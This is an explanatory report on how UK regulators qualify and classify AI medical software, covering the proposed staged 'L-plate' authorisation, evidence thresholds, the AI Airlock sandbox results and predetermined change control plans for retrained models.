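The Commission's first recommendation concerns two decisions about a healthcare AI product, which are whether it is a medical device (qualification) and which risk class it belongs to (classification). These decisions determine how much scrutiny the product gets. The MHRA will consult on both in 2027, according to its announcement *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026).

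The manufacturer makes the first judgement on whether its software is a medical device and, if so, which risk class it falls into. If the software is not a device, the company has no duty under device law to register it, monitor its performance or report harm. If it is, the expensive step for a small software firm is usually moving from Class I to Class IIa, where checks by an approved body begin.

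### The Class I problem

According to HTN, the Commission found that many companies declare their AI devices and software to be Class I, which limits understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. No one outside the company has to review a Class I manufacturer's evidence before sale. The Commission thought that some of these products may need more oversight than self-registration before anyone uses them.

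This is partly because the rules are old. Device classification has historically focused on physical harm, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which reports a February 2026 discussion among companies, clinicians, regulators and patient representatives. Rule 10's criteria for Class IIa include direct diagnosis and the monitoring of vital processes, but the others concern devices that send energy into the body or image radioactive drugs inside it. A program that only supplies information can easily fall outside all of these criteria and end up in Class I.

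A program that recommends a dose of blood thinner for a patient a doctor has already diagnosed is a medical device because it has a medical purpose. But it doesn't diagnose anything, so on a plain reading of the rules it belongs in Class I, even though a wrong dose could cause a fatal bleed.

The rules are also vague where they matter most. Workshop delegates could not tell whether a language model allows "direct diagnosis" when it tells a user she has low iron, or only when it tells her she is anaemic. When a rule is this unclear, companies have a financial reason to argue for the lower class.

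Some companies may have had a commercial reason to register in Class I even if their products barely qualified as devices. Suppliers of AI note-taking software previously needed a Class I registration to join an NHS supplier registry, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. Delegates at the AI Airlock workshop worried that companies could present self-certification as a mark of quality. They wanted the MHRA to rethink the registration process and to explain publicly that a device's class doesn't guarantee its safety.

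Class I therefore probably contains some products that need closer checks and others that may not need device regulation at all. Moving everything up a class would bring closer checks to the first group, but it would also tighten the rules for the second.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission wants a clearer legal definition of a medical device, so that companies know when software and AI products fall under device law. It also wants a new classification system that accounts for clinical risk and the device's lifecycle, addresses the "known limitations" of self-declared Class I, and treats low-risk devices proportionately. It left the MHRA to work out the new boundaries.

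The current definition has at least one gap, because the list of medical purposes in the 2002 Regulations omits prediction and prognosis. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) includes both words when it explains why particular products are or are not devices. A program that estimates how long a cancer patient will live does not obviously diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat anything, so its maker could reach different conclusions about whether it is a device depending on which list they used.

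The workshop delegates favoured classifying software by the harm a wrong output could do, whatever the technology behind it. A mistake in summarising a patient's allergies, for example, could matter far more than most other mistakes in the same document. They also pointed out that even a low error rate can affect many patients once a product is widely used. A system built on these ideas could put the blood-thinner program in a higher class than a sleep diary.

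Regulators who take a product's lifecycle into account might treat products that do the same job differently. For example, a company that retrains its program every month may need a plan for testing its updates, even if the program starts out as accurate as a competitor's fixed version.

### Ambient voice technology as a test case

It can be hard to decide whether software that listens to consultations and drafts notes is a medical device. In *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*, the government said regulatory uncertainty was holding these products back. The MHRA published its guidance on them on 29 July 2026, six weeks before the Commission reported. In a joint letter also dated 29 July, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA told NHS leaders that the guidance reflected the Commission's recommendation for a clear approach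 in proportion to risk.

The table below covers eight of the guidance's nine examples. The ninth is the summarising program that counts as a device because its maker advertises that it guides diagnosis.

| What the product does | Medical device? | The MHRA's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribes a consultation | No | It only documents the conversation |
| Summarises a consultation | No | It adds nothing beyond what people discussed |
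| Sorts details into lists of problems, medicines or orders | No | It derives no new information to influence a decision |
| Suggests clinical codes | No | It matches codes to terms that someone actually used |
| Drafts a letter or discharge summary, using the patient's record | No | It presents existing information |
| Offers "insights" with possible diagnoses or treatments | Yes | The feature has a medical purpose, despite the disclaimers |
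| Analyses dictation and test results to suggest diagnoses | Yes | The clinician is meant to rely on its output |
| Chooses and orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes | It takes decisions that a clinician would otherwise take |

In all five exempt examples, a clinician reviews what the software produces. The software may record, shorten and rearrange information, but it becomes a medical device once its maker intends it to add a clinical judgement.

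Suppose a patient tells her GP about a cough that has lasted six weeks. A program that writes this down, drafts a referral letter and suggests the code for "cough" is outside device law. If it were also designed to add "consider lung cancer" to the summary because she mentioned smoking and weight loss, it would be a device, probably in Class IIa, because it would support the doctor in making a diagnosis. That line might be the most useful part of the summary, so a company may have to choose between a more helpful product and a cheaper route to market.

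The Royal College of Physicians objects that summarising already involves judgement. A program that condenses a ten-minute conversation has to select what is important enough to keep. If it omits a patient's weight loss, the next doctor to read the notes may not think of cancer. The college also fears that regulators will treat similar products differently because of how companies market them, and that clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors. The BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that other doctors and patient advocates were also dismayed, because the decision relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The trade association techUK welcomed the clarity in its statement, *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

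The college's argument is strongest on human review, the main protection for patients in the exempt examples. At the AI Airlock workshop, delegates discussed TORTUS, a note-taking product whose maker had declared it Class I. They described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians find the software accurate, come to trust it and stop checking the notes. Human review could therefore become less reliable as the product improves, and clinicians could miss the few errors that remain. Delegates added that connecting TORTUS more deeply to patients' records could make its errors more serious.

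Putting every note-taker in Class I would not have solved this, because the manufacturer would still have assessed the accuracy of its own product. The main loss from the exemption comes after sale, when the maker of an exempt product has no duty under device law to investigate a dangerous omission or report it to the MHRA. The joint letter asks NHS organisations to do much of this work instead, by training staff, monitoring risks, and signing contracts that let them audit the supplier and deal with changes to its AI model. A hospital can do this for its own patients, but it may never hear that the same fault has appeared in another hospital.

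The boundary will also need frequent review, because these products are gaining functions quickly. The letter tells NHS organisations to buy software that can connect to their patient records, and says the software is expected to progress to tasks such as ordering medicines and tests. A hospital could buy a note-taker as an administrative tool and find after an update that it is using a medical device. The letter asks hospitals to have a process for spotting such a change.

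### Chatbots that people ask about their health

The law firm Bristows points out in *New MHRA guidance on regulation of Ambient Voice Technology (AI Scribes)* that note-taking products commonly use the same language models as ChatGPT and Claude. The same model could therefore be part of a certified device in a clinic and fall outside device law on a patient's phone, because the makers of the two products have stated different purposes for them.

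Under the MHRA's July guidance for note-taking software, misuse and unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new intended purpose. The same reasoning applies to general-purpose chatbots, which do not become medical devices just because many people ask them about chest pain.

However, a company cannot rely entirely on its own description of its product. The MHRA expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would expect from the product's design and presentation. If a chatbot's advert showed a father photographing his child's rash and getting a diagnosis, small print about seeing a doctor would probably not keep the chatbot outside medical device law.

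At its December 2025 meeting, the Commission discussed how to oversee AI sold directly to consumers, but the MHRA's minutes record no conclusion. The Commission's later proposal for a clearer definition could bring some chatbots under device law or confirm that they are outside it.

Delegates at the AI Airlock workshop went further and strongly recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, although their views are not MHRA policy. They worried that a regulated health app may refuse questions outside its tested use, and that a frustrated user may then turn to a general chatbot that answers anything. Strict rules for devices alone could therefore send patients to the products with the least oversight. But the MHRA cannot use device law to enforce the delegates' recommendation on products that are not devices.

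The workshop also considered Nu, an AI health coach that the digital healthcare provider Numan presents as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have Nu explain users' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would come close to counting as a medical device once it interpreted a person's own medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. Telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day is normally lifestyle advice, but delegates thought it could be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs.

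Under one suggested test, a product would probably be a device if its output read "You have this disease", but not if it read "You may have this disease", since the second leaves the decision to the user. This test looks easy to evade, because a developer could train a model to include "may" every time without making its advice any safer. It also fits poorly with existing MHRA guidance on risk classes, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a member of the public.

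Delegates also had a more ambitious idea, to let a product's actual functions and risks decide whether it is a device. This would close the gap that chatbots now fall into, but it would be difficult to apply to them. An approved body can test an X-ray reader on X-rays, whereas a general chatbot might face any medical question, from any user, in any wording. A wider definition could also catch more ordinary software. techUK had already warned about "blurred boundaries with general-purpose AI" and asked the MHRA to avoid capturing such products unintentionally.

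A lighter option would make all products used in healthcare visible to a regulator, including those that are not devices, without requiring a full quality management system. Delegates also suggested that companies near the boundary publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they stop it from drifting into medical use. Both ideas suit a company like Numan, which has chosen to work in health, but they would do less about a general chatbot whose maker does not see itself as a healthcare supplier.

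The MHRA is still working out which software counts as a medical device, and in which risk class. At a conference in Boston in October 2026, British and American regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### How the EU classes similar software

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices also defines a device by its intended purpose, but its definition expressly includes prediction and prognosis. Its Rule 11 sets the risk classes for software. A program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It moves up to Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Most other software is Class I, apart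 from some programs that monitor the body.

The blood-thinner program would therefore need an outside assessment in the EU, and could be in Class III. The Leeds company's X-ray reader is in Class IIa in Great Britain but could be in a higher class in the EU, because a missed cancer may become incurable. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules, so a hospital in Belfast may be able to count on an outside assessment where a hospital in Leeds cannot.

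### Would reclassification cost too much?

Adopting something like Rule 11 would move many products out of self-declaration. Preparing for an audit could take up much of a year's work for a company with six employees, while a large manufacturer already has staff who do little else. Approved bodies would receive many applications at once, and makers of higher-risk devices could wait behind makers of fairly simple software. According to the MHRA's minutes, commissioners already thought at their February meeting that the current system was under significant strain.

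Industry raised similar concerns in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026). One organisation warned that overly burdensome rules could hold back AI that would benefit patients, and techUK objected to classifying too many AI products as medical devices. Before the Commission existed, the government had promised that its legal changes would stay "light-touch for software and AI products", according to HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025).

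The Commission said checks should be proportionate to risk. It said only that some Class I products may need more than self-registration, which does not have to mean a full audit. The MHRA could, for instance, ask a company to justify its choice of class or publish a summary of its evidence before the product goes on sale. Clearer rules might even save small firms money. Workshop delegates saw the complexity of the current rules as a significant barrier to innovation, especially for new manufacturers.

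The extra cost of reclassification would fall mostly on firms that sell only on the British market, many of which are probably small. A company that sells in the EU has to meet Rule 11 anyway, and under the government's plan to recognise CE marks indefinitely, it would not need a second assessment in Great Britain. That plan also limits how strict British classes can usefully be, because a company could avoid classes much stricter than the EU's by using a CE mark, unless the new legislation prevented it.

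Proportionality is a convincing reply for products at either end of the risk scale, since few people would demand an audit of a sleep diary or object to one for the blood-thinner program. Products in between are harder to classify, such as an app that tells patients whether to see a GP this week or wait. If the MHRA puts most of these in Class IIa, approved bodies could face the backlog that industry fears, but if it leaves them in Class I, much of the problem the Commission identified will remain.

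## Staged authorisation, or L plates for new AI

Redrawing the risk classes would still leave a device either on the market or off it, so the Commission recommended that the MHRA introduce an intermediate stage, called staged authorisation. Hospitals could use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits while its maker gathers evidence from real patients. A model that did well would then receive a fuller authorisation. The MHRA likened the idea to the L plates on a learner driver's car, and hopes it will give UK patients "world-first access" to promising models.

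In Great Britain a learner driver holds a provisional licence and displays a red letter L on the front and back of the car. Someone over 21 who has held a full licence for at least three years must sit beside the learner. Learners may drive on a motorway only with an approved instructor and in a car with dual controls. To drive alone, they must pass a theory test and then a practical test with an independent examiner.

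The comparison with learner drivers suits AI because tests on stored data can't fully judge a medical program, just as driving in an empty car park can't fully judge a driver. It fits less well in other ways, since a learner drives only one car, while copies of the same program can make the same mistake in 30 hospitals on one morning. A supervising passenger can also see the lorry that the learner has missed, but a doctor supervising a program that predicts which patients will deteriorate may have no way to tell that it has missed someone until that patient gets worse.

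### From entry to full authorisation

A staged authorisation would sit between a clinical investigation and a full UKCA or CE mark. The middle column of the table is based on the MHRA's announcement and HTN's account of the Commission's report. The government has so far promised only to explore the pathway, so the questions in the last column are still unanswered.

| Step | What the Commission proposed | What is still undecided |
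|---|---|---|
| Entry | New AI models | How new a model must be, which risk classes qualify, and how much evidence it needs first |
| Host | Partnerships with providers that can demonstrate sufficient "AI readiness" | The standard of readiness, and who checks it |
| Supervision | Close supervision, tight guardrails and extra risk controls | Whether a clinician must check every output, and any cap on patients or sites |
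| Evidence | Real-world data on safety and performance | Which outcomes count, how many cases are enough, and who pays |
| Exit | Fuller authorisation for a device that demonstrates both | The pass mark, the time limit, and how to withdraw a device that fails |

The Leeds company's X-ray reader would not be an obvious candidate for staged authorisation. Looking for lung cancer on a chest X-ray is a narrow task, and the company can test the reader on thousands of stored images before an approved body examines the results. A program that drafts a full report on any kind of scan would be a better fit, because no collection of stored images covers every kind of case it might be used on. Commissioners agreed in March 2026 that someone would first have to define a "novel" AI system, according to the MHRA's minutes.

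The plan to recognise CE marks indefinitely makes the entry standard more important. Companies with a CE mark could skip the supervised stage, so the L-plate route would attract mostly products that have not met the EU's requirements. Some would be too new for the usual tests, and others would have weak evidence. In the foreword to the Commission's report, which the MHRA published, Denniston and Hughes wrote that the system should keep out technologies that are "unsafe, ineffective or not yet ready". The pathway fits that aim only if the MHRA sets a minimum standard for supervised use and turns away products that fall below it.

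A sensible minimum might include good accuracy on data from hospitals that took no part in training the model. It might also include a period of silent running, in which the software processes live cases but staff do not see its output.

At the March meeting, commissioners also considered a proposal to accredit providers with a high level of AI readiness and give them earlier access to AI systems. A provider would have to show that it had the digital infrastructure, governance and skills to deploy AI safely. The scheme would have tiers, and commissioners thought providers would need incentives to move up them. They wanted a fast way to settle disputes, so that long court cases would not interrupt early access. The chair stressed that nobody was actively developing the proposal.

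The Commission's final recommendation keeps the partnerships with AI-ready providers. Providers use its readiness toolbox to assess themselves. This may be enough for a fully authorised product, but a hospital that wants to be the first to get a new system has a reason to rate itself generously.

Using only the best-prepared hospitals would also make the evidence less representative of other hospitals, because a device's results depend partly on the hospital's equipment and staff. The MHRA could address this by adding ordinary hospitals at a second stage, before it grants full authorisation.

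The MHRA might, for example, allow the X-ray reader only for adults, only with certain scanners, or only while a consultant is on duty. Written limits may not be enough for a product built on a language model, so its limits have to be built into the software too. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) warns that such a device may begin to perform functions beyond its intended purpose if it lacks active guardrails, which are controls within the software that block certain requests or answers.

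Two of the Commission's other recommendations would support staged authorisation. One, quoted in *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026), would match post-market surveillance to a device's risks, benefits and "related uncertainty", which is usually greatest when a device is new. The other would let regulators identify the AI devices in use and their versions. Without that information, a company could gather half its evidence on one version and half on the next, and nobody could tell which version had qualified for authorisation.

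The word "fuller" allows for more than two stages. A device might move from three hospitals to 30, or from having doctors check every output to having them check a sample. It might also return to an earlier stage after a bad update.

### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose the Leeds company's reader runs under supervision until radiologists have confirmed cancer in *n* patients, and it has flagged all of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero, because the result could be luck. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

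The usual 95% standard rules out any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is roughly *p* = 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the reader misses none of 300 cancers, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. It would need 3,000 cancers without a miss to lower that limit to 0.1%.

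One miss in 300 cancers would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the company would then need about 470 cancers in total, with no second miss, to bring it back to 1%.

All of these figures count patients who have the disease. The number of X-rays needed to find 300 such patients depends on how common the disease is. The table assumes that a hospital takes 50,000 relevant X-rays a year.

| How common the condition is | X-rays needed to find 300 cases | Time at one hospital | Time at 20 hospitals |
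|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 X-rays | 30,000 | 7 months | 11 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 6 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 million | 60 years | 3 years |

After a year at one hospital, a reader for the rarest condition in the table would have met about five cases. If it caught all five, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. (The exact formula gives this figure, since the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.)

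For rare conditions, the MHRA would have to either admit many hospitals to the supervised trial, which would loosen the limits that make the first stage safe, or keep the trial small and accept weaker evidence. The small patient groups that Tallon mentioned to the House of Lords committee may have the most to gain from early access, but products for them would take the longest to prove.

Even 300 cases may be weaker evidence for the MHRA than they seem. If only 15 of the patients were under 40, the software could detect every cancer in that group and still have a true miss rate as high as 18% for that age group. Somebody also has to find the cancers independently of the software. If radiologists rely on its marks, a tumour that both the software and the radiologist miss is not counted, at least until the patient comes back months later with symptoms.

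A 1% limit may also be the wrong target. Radiologists miss cancers too, so a reader that misses more than 1% could still improve care. To find out, the company would need a different study that compares radiologists' results with and without the reader, instead of counting the reader's misses.

### What AI Airlock has tested

The MHRA has some experience of testing AI in hospitals before settling the rules. Its regulatory sandbox, AI Airlock, is a controlled setting in which companies and regulators use real products to find out where existing rules fail or need explaining. The pilot ran from spring 2024 to March 2025. It drew 40 applications, of which five went forward and four completed the programme, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). Tests took place in expert workshops, on computers and in hospitals. In the hospital tests, the AI ran alongside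 doctors on real, anonymised patient data, but nobody used its output to make decisions about patients.

Staged authorisation would differ from a sandbox mainly by giving a company permission to have its product used in patients' care, with a route to wider sale. A sandbox helps the regulator learn about its own rules and gives the company test results and advice. The Commission separately recommended using sandboxes more, partly to develop safe ways of deploying AI, so the MHRA could test the L-plate stage in one before offering it generally.

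A pilot project shows that a product can do well in tests and still have rare errors that the tests could miss. AutoMedica's SmartGuideline looks up passages in NICE guidelines before its language model answers a clinical question. When testers asked 436 medical questions, SmartGuideline gave no invented answers, while a baseline model gave 23. By the rule of three, SmartGuideline would invent answers to fewer than about 0.7% of similar questions. This is a large improvement on the baseline's 5%, but a service that answered 10,000 questions a week could still give up to about 70 invented answers. The MHRA likewise concluded that tests before sale may not reveal rare errors of this kind and that surveillance has to look for them afterwards.

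Philips worked with the MHRA on 4,000 artificial radiology reports written by a language model, an approach companies might hope to use where real cases are scarce. The project also used a language model to judge the reports, and the MHRA concluded that this could reinforce the first model's errors instead of catching them. Artificial cases of rare diseases may also be unreliable, because the model that generates them may have been trained on few real examples.

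Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven candidates chosen from 51 applications. They included the note-taker TORTUS, Numan's health coach, an NHS England tool that summarises hospital stays for discharge letters, and Eye2Gene, which detects genetic eye disease. The programme covered three problems: keeping a product within its intended purpose, judging AI that analyses laboratory samples, and managing updates and surveillance.

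The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) reports that real-world performance can be difficult to reproduce in controlled settings, which supports the basic case for an L-plate stage. Phase 2 also showed that a statistically significant change may not be clinically important, which matters when setting the pass mark. A company that tests its AI on enough X-rays could detect a fall in accuracy too small to affect any patient's care, while one that tests on too few could miss a dangerous fall.

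An outside evaluation by the research agency Woodnewton found that participants were satisfied with Phase 2. Their most consistent request was for the MHRA to turn what it had learned into clearer guidance.

Phase 3 has government funding for three years from April 2026. The MHRA opened applications on 6 October and planned to choose the first developers in November. Phase 3 focuses on monitoring devices after deployment, so it will test surveillance, which an L-plate stage would depend on, more than the decision to let a device in. A separate London sandbox may come closer to staged authorisation. The MHRA, NHS England and London's health innovation networks plan to select up to ten AI device makers to work with the NHS in live clinical settings and gather evidence on safety and effectiveness.

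### Does the promised evidence arrive?

Several existing schemes let patients use a product before the evidence is complete. Their record matters because a company that already has customers has less reason to finish its studies, especially if the results might be bad.

Conditional approval of medicines is the closest parallel, since it concerns permission to sell. In the EU, a company can get a conditional authorisation for a medicine that meets an unmet need if the early evidence is favourable and the company agrees to supply more. The authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed. Great Britain has a similar scheme. The European Medicines Agency reviewed the first ten years of the EU scheme and counted 30 conditional authorisations. By 2016 the agency had converted 11 of them to standard ones. This took about four years on average, so a temporary authorisation can remain in place for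 several years. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and 17 were still conditional. Many of the 17 were recent, so the count does not mean that most companies failed to supply the further evidence.

American figures cover a longer follow-up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives some cancer drugs accelerated approval based on early signs such as shrinking tumours, and requires a further trial to confirm the benefit. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use of a drug. After more than five years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, ten had been dropped, and seven were still waiting. Only 20 of the 46 had shown in a confirmatory trial that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life, the outcomes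 patients would care about most. The FDA had therefore given at least nine regular approvals on evidence that showed neither.

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps from an official directory, and the statutory health insurers pay for them. An app that cannot yet prove its benefit can be listed provisionally for a year, with a possible extension of up to another year. By the end of 2024 the directory had admitted nearly 70 apps, roughly four in five of them provisionally at first, according to figures from the insurers' national association. Most of those that reached the end of the trial period gained a permanent place, some after an extension, while a handful left the directory. The deadline seems to have worked, although the insurers have complained about paying high prices for apps before they had shown any benefit.

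The German apps are an easier case than new diagnostic AI. Each needs a CE mark before it can enter the scheme, so the provisional period mainly tests whether it helps patients enough to justify the cost. Most are also fairly low-risk products, such as programs for insomnia or back pain.

NICE's early value assessment, which began in 2022, also comes after the safety checks. NICE can recommend that the NHS use a promising technology while its maker gathers more evidence, or it can restrict the technology to research. In 2025 it allowed urgent care services to use four AI products that look for broken bones on X-rays while more evidence was gathered. In 2023, by contrast, it wanted more research before the NHS used AI to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. The scheme is too new to judge reliably how often makers deliver the evidence.

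These records suggest that devices could linger in the L-plate stage unless the MHRA sets an end date. The learner driver's licence is a poor model for this, because it lasts for ten years and nobody has to take the test. Most learners take it because they want to drive alone. A company needs a similar incentive, and it would have little to gain from the second stage if it could sell to the whole NHS at full price during the first. Capping the number of host hospitals would give the maker of a good device a reason to finish its study, and would also limit the harm from a bad one.

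The MHRA could also require the study to be under way before any hospital uses the device. The US Congress gave the FDA a similar power over accelerated approvals in 2022, after years of complaints about late trials. AI companies would have less excuse than drug companies for missing a deadline, at least for common conditions. A busy hospital can supply hundreds of cases in months, while a cancer trial may have to wait years for survival data.

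Ending an authorisation would still be awkward, because a hospital that has reorganised its rota around a program, or left a radiologist's post unfilled, will not want to lose the program. The MHRA could reduce this problem by requiring hosts to keep enough staff to work without the program for as long as it lacks full authorisation.

### Patients as test subjects

Some patients will object that the NHS would be experimenting on them. In *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*, Denniston argued that safety has to be central to the new framework, but that people do not try to live in "absolute safety" in normal life. Waiting can also harm patients, for example if a tired doctor misses a tumour that a program would have found.

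A better reply is that patients already take part in a looser kind of experiment. Once a device has its certificate, the company can sell it to every hospital in the country, even if nobody knows how it will perform in most of them. A supervised stage would expose fewer patients to the same uncertainty and make someone responsible for monitoring the device. This reply works only for devices that would have reached the NHS anyway. If the current rules would have kept a device out, its patients face a new risk, and the case for exposing them has to rest on what they themselves stand to gain.

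The risk depends on the supervision. If a radiologist reads each X-ray before seeing the software's marks, a tumour the software misses leaves the patient no worse off than today. The main harm would come from false alarms, which lead to worry and extra scans. But this saves no time, and the hospital must pay for both the software and the full human reading. A safe first stage would therefore bring hospitals few of the savings AI companies advertise, and some might take part only if paid.

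Consent is harder to settle because the L-plate stage has features of both research and ordinary use. Patients normally have to agree to take part in a clinical investigation, but a hospital does not usually ask for separate consent each time it uses an approved device. The L-plate stage would therefore make the HRA's request for a clearer line between the two more urgent. According to Burges Salmon's *What future UK regulation of AI in healthcare looks like now*, patients stressed involvement and consent in the Commission's call for evidence, while healthcare professionals wanted a proportionate approach to explaining AI.

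Individual consent is practical for a health app that a patient chooses to open. It is much less practical for a program that sorts emergency brain scans, because the patient may be unconscious. One workable rule would depend on how directly the software affects care. Hospitals could give patients notice and a right to opt out where a doctor still makes an independent decision, and ask for explicit consent where the output can change treatment before anyone checks it.

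### Supervisors who trust the software too much

The L-plate stage relies on people to catch the software's mistakes, but one of the AI Airlock pilot projects suggests they may get worse at it. In that pilot, Newton's Tree tested a monitoring dashboard with chest X-ray software at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The dashboard tracked image quality, changes in the AI's output, and how often human readers agreed with it. Each site had four readers, and the testing covered 180 reports.

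Agreement with the AI stayed fairly stable in Leeds but rose over time in Glasgow, which the MHRA treated as a possible sign of automation bias. The Leeds group had one trainee and three radiographers with over ten years' experience each, all working between nine and five. The Glasgow group had four trainees working irregular hours, including night shifts.

This evidence is weak. The analysis was interim, and with so few readers, one person could have produced the trend. The design cannot separate the effects of inexperience and tiredness. Rising agreement might also mean that the trainees were learning, from the software or from practice. Still, a hospital would want to know about such a pattern, and would probably not have noticed it without the dashboard.

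Phase 2, in which delegates discussed the same risk with TORTUS, led the MHRA to conclude that treating human oversight as a fixed safety control may be inadequate. The passenger supervising a learner driver relaxes as the learner improves, usually with good reason. With AI, the supervisor's trust comes mostly from common cases, and the software may be much weaker on rare ones. A supervisor who has seen software that reads scans find hundreds of cancers may have stopped checking for the one it will miss.

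Hospitals can guard against doctors agreeing with the software too readily. Doctors can record their own opinion before they see the software's result. Hospitals can also mix in X-rays with known answers, including some that the software gets wrong, and count how often staff notice the errors. A dashboard can flag doctors who have begun to agree with every result. However, the pilot did not settle how much agreement should trigger an investigation, and there is no established method for deciding this.

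Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal claims, welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. She agreed with the Commission that professionals should not answer for risks they cannot realistically manage. An L-plate scheme could easily create such risks for supervising clinicians. For example, a doctor given 200 AI outputs to check in one shift could not examine each of them properly, but would still be named as the supervisor for all of them.

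## Approving changes to an AI device in advance

An AI device that receives full authorisation will still need updates. A hospital may buy scanners that produce sharper images than those in the training data, or begin to treat patients who were barely represented in that data. If a product runs on another company's language model, that company may release a better model or withdraw the old one. Some models retrain in batches or continuously, and Baker McKenzie's *AI as a medical device* (2023) warns that even small changes from this retraining can raise safety concerns.

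### Why an update can mean a new assessment

A company whose device has a certificate must tell its approved body before making a substantial change, and the body decides whether the change needs further review. A company that retrains its software every quarter could have to do this four times a year. Even limited changes may trigger reassessment under the current rules, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop*, which covers a February 2026 meeting on device updates.

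Great Britain has no AI-specific guidance on which changes are significant. At the workshop, the MHRA tried out a draft flowchart with questions about whether an update altered the device's intended purpose, what had changed in the product or model, and what the impact would be. Delegates thought the size of a technical change was a poor guide to its importance. For example, moving a decimal point on a screen might take a programmer five minutes but lead a nurse to misread a dose, while retraining a model on thousands more patients of a kind it already handles well might make little difference.

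Delegates broadly agreed that a change is probably significant if it extends a device from adults to children, or from professionals to the public. They disagreed about devices with a purpose as broad as "all patients", because that wording could already cover groups on whom the company has barely tested the device.

### What a change control plan contains

With a predetermined change control plan, a company gets approval for a series of updates before it makes them. Each later update that stays within the plan can go ahead without a full reassessment. A plan needs four things:

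- **The planned changes.** The company lists what it expects to alter, such as the training data, and what it will leave alone.
- **The method.** The company states how it will make and test each change, release it, and return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.
- **The limits.** The plan sets the results that an update must achieve for the company to release it without new approval.
- **The impact assessment.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.

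A plan cannot cover a new intended purpose or a move to a higher risk class. Workshop delegates also wanted to exclude any change whose effects the company cannot adequately monitor.

The makers of Eye2Gene, the tool for genetic eye disease, would like to add genes as scientists link them to the disease. Delegates thought a plan might cover this if it named the new genes in advance and the company had enough evidence before sale. Adding any other genes would require reassessment. The company might also amend its plan later if its approved body agreed.

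The MHRA and its American and Canadian counterparts published five principles for predetermined change control plans in October 2023, according to Taylor Wessing's *The current position of the MHRA on regulating software and AI*. Under the principles, which the MHRA introduces in *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, plans should be focused, based on risk and evidence, transparent, and designed for the device's whole life. The principles are not law. The MHRA said at the time that they should reduce the burden on manufacturers and free resources for improving products.

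### A skin-cancer program with quarterly retraining

Suppose a company in Bristol sells a program, used in pharmacies, that examines photographs of moles and flags suspicious ones for a dermatologist. The company and its limits are invented for illustration, but DeepX AI, which took part in the workshop, makes a product that does a similar job.

The company's plan lets it retrain the same model every quarter on newly confirmed cases. The program must remain for adults only, use the same cameras, and send every mole it flags to a dermatologist. The company tests each version on 1,000 images of cancers and 4,000 of harmless moles, none of which it ever uses for training. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the program flags, and specificity is the share of harmless moles that it clears. Because 100 of the cancers are on darker skin, the plan can set a separate limit for them.

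| Test | Limit in the plan | Approved version | April update | July update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | At least 94% | 95.0% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| Sensitivity, darker skin | At least 90% | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Specificity | At least 78% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Outcome | | | Release under the plan | No release under the plan |

The April update passes every test. The company records the results, tells the pharmacies and dermatologists what has changed, and releases the update to a few sites before the rest. It keeps the approved version ready in case the update does worse in practice.

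The July update has even better overall results, catching 14 more cancers than the approved version and sending 120 fewer harmless moles to a dermatologist. But it misses 14 of the 100 cancers on darker skin, compared with nine for the approved version. The company can retrain the model and try again, or submit the July version to its approved body for a fresh assessment. Meanwhile, pharmacies keep using the April version.

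In October the company wants people to use the program at home on their own phones. The company has to take this change back to the approved body, however well the program scores, because its users would be members of the public instead of professionals.

The limit for darker skin addresses one of the workshop's main concerns, that good overall results can hide poor performance in one group. But 100 cancers are too few for a precise test. On a fresh set of 100, a version that truly catches 91% of cancers would score below 90% almost three times in ten by chance. With 1,000 cancers, it would still do so about one time in eight.

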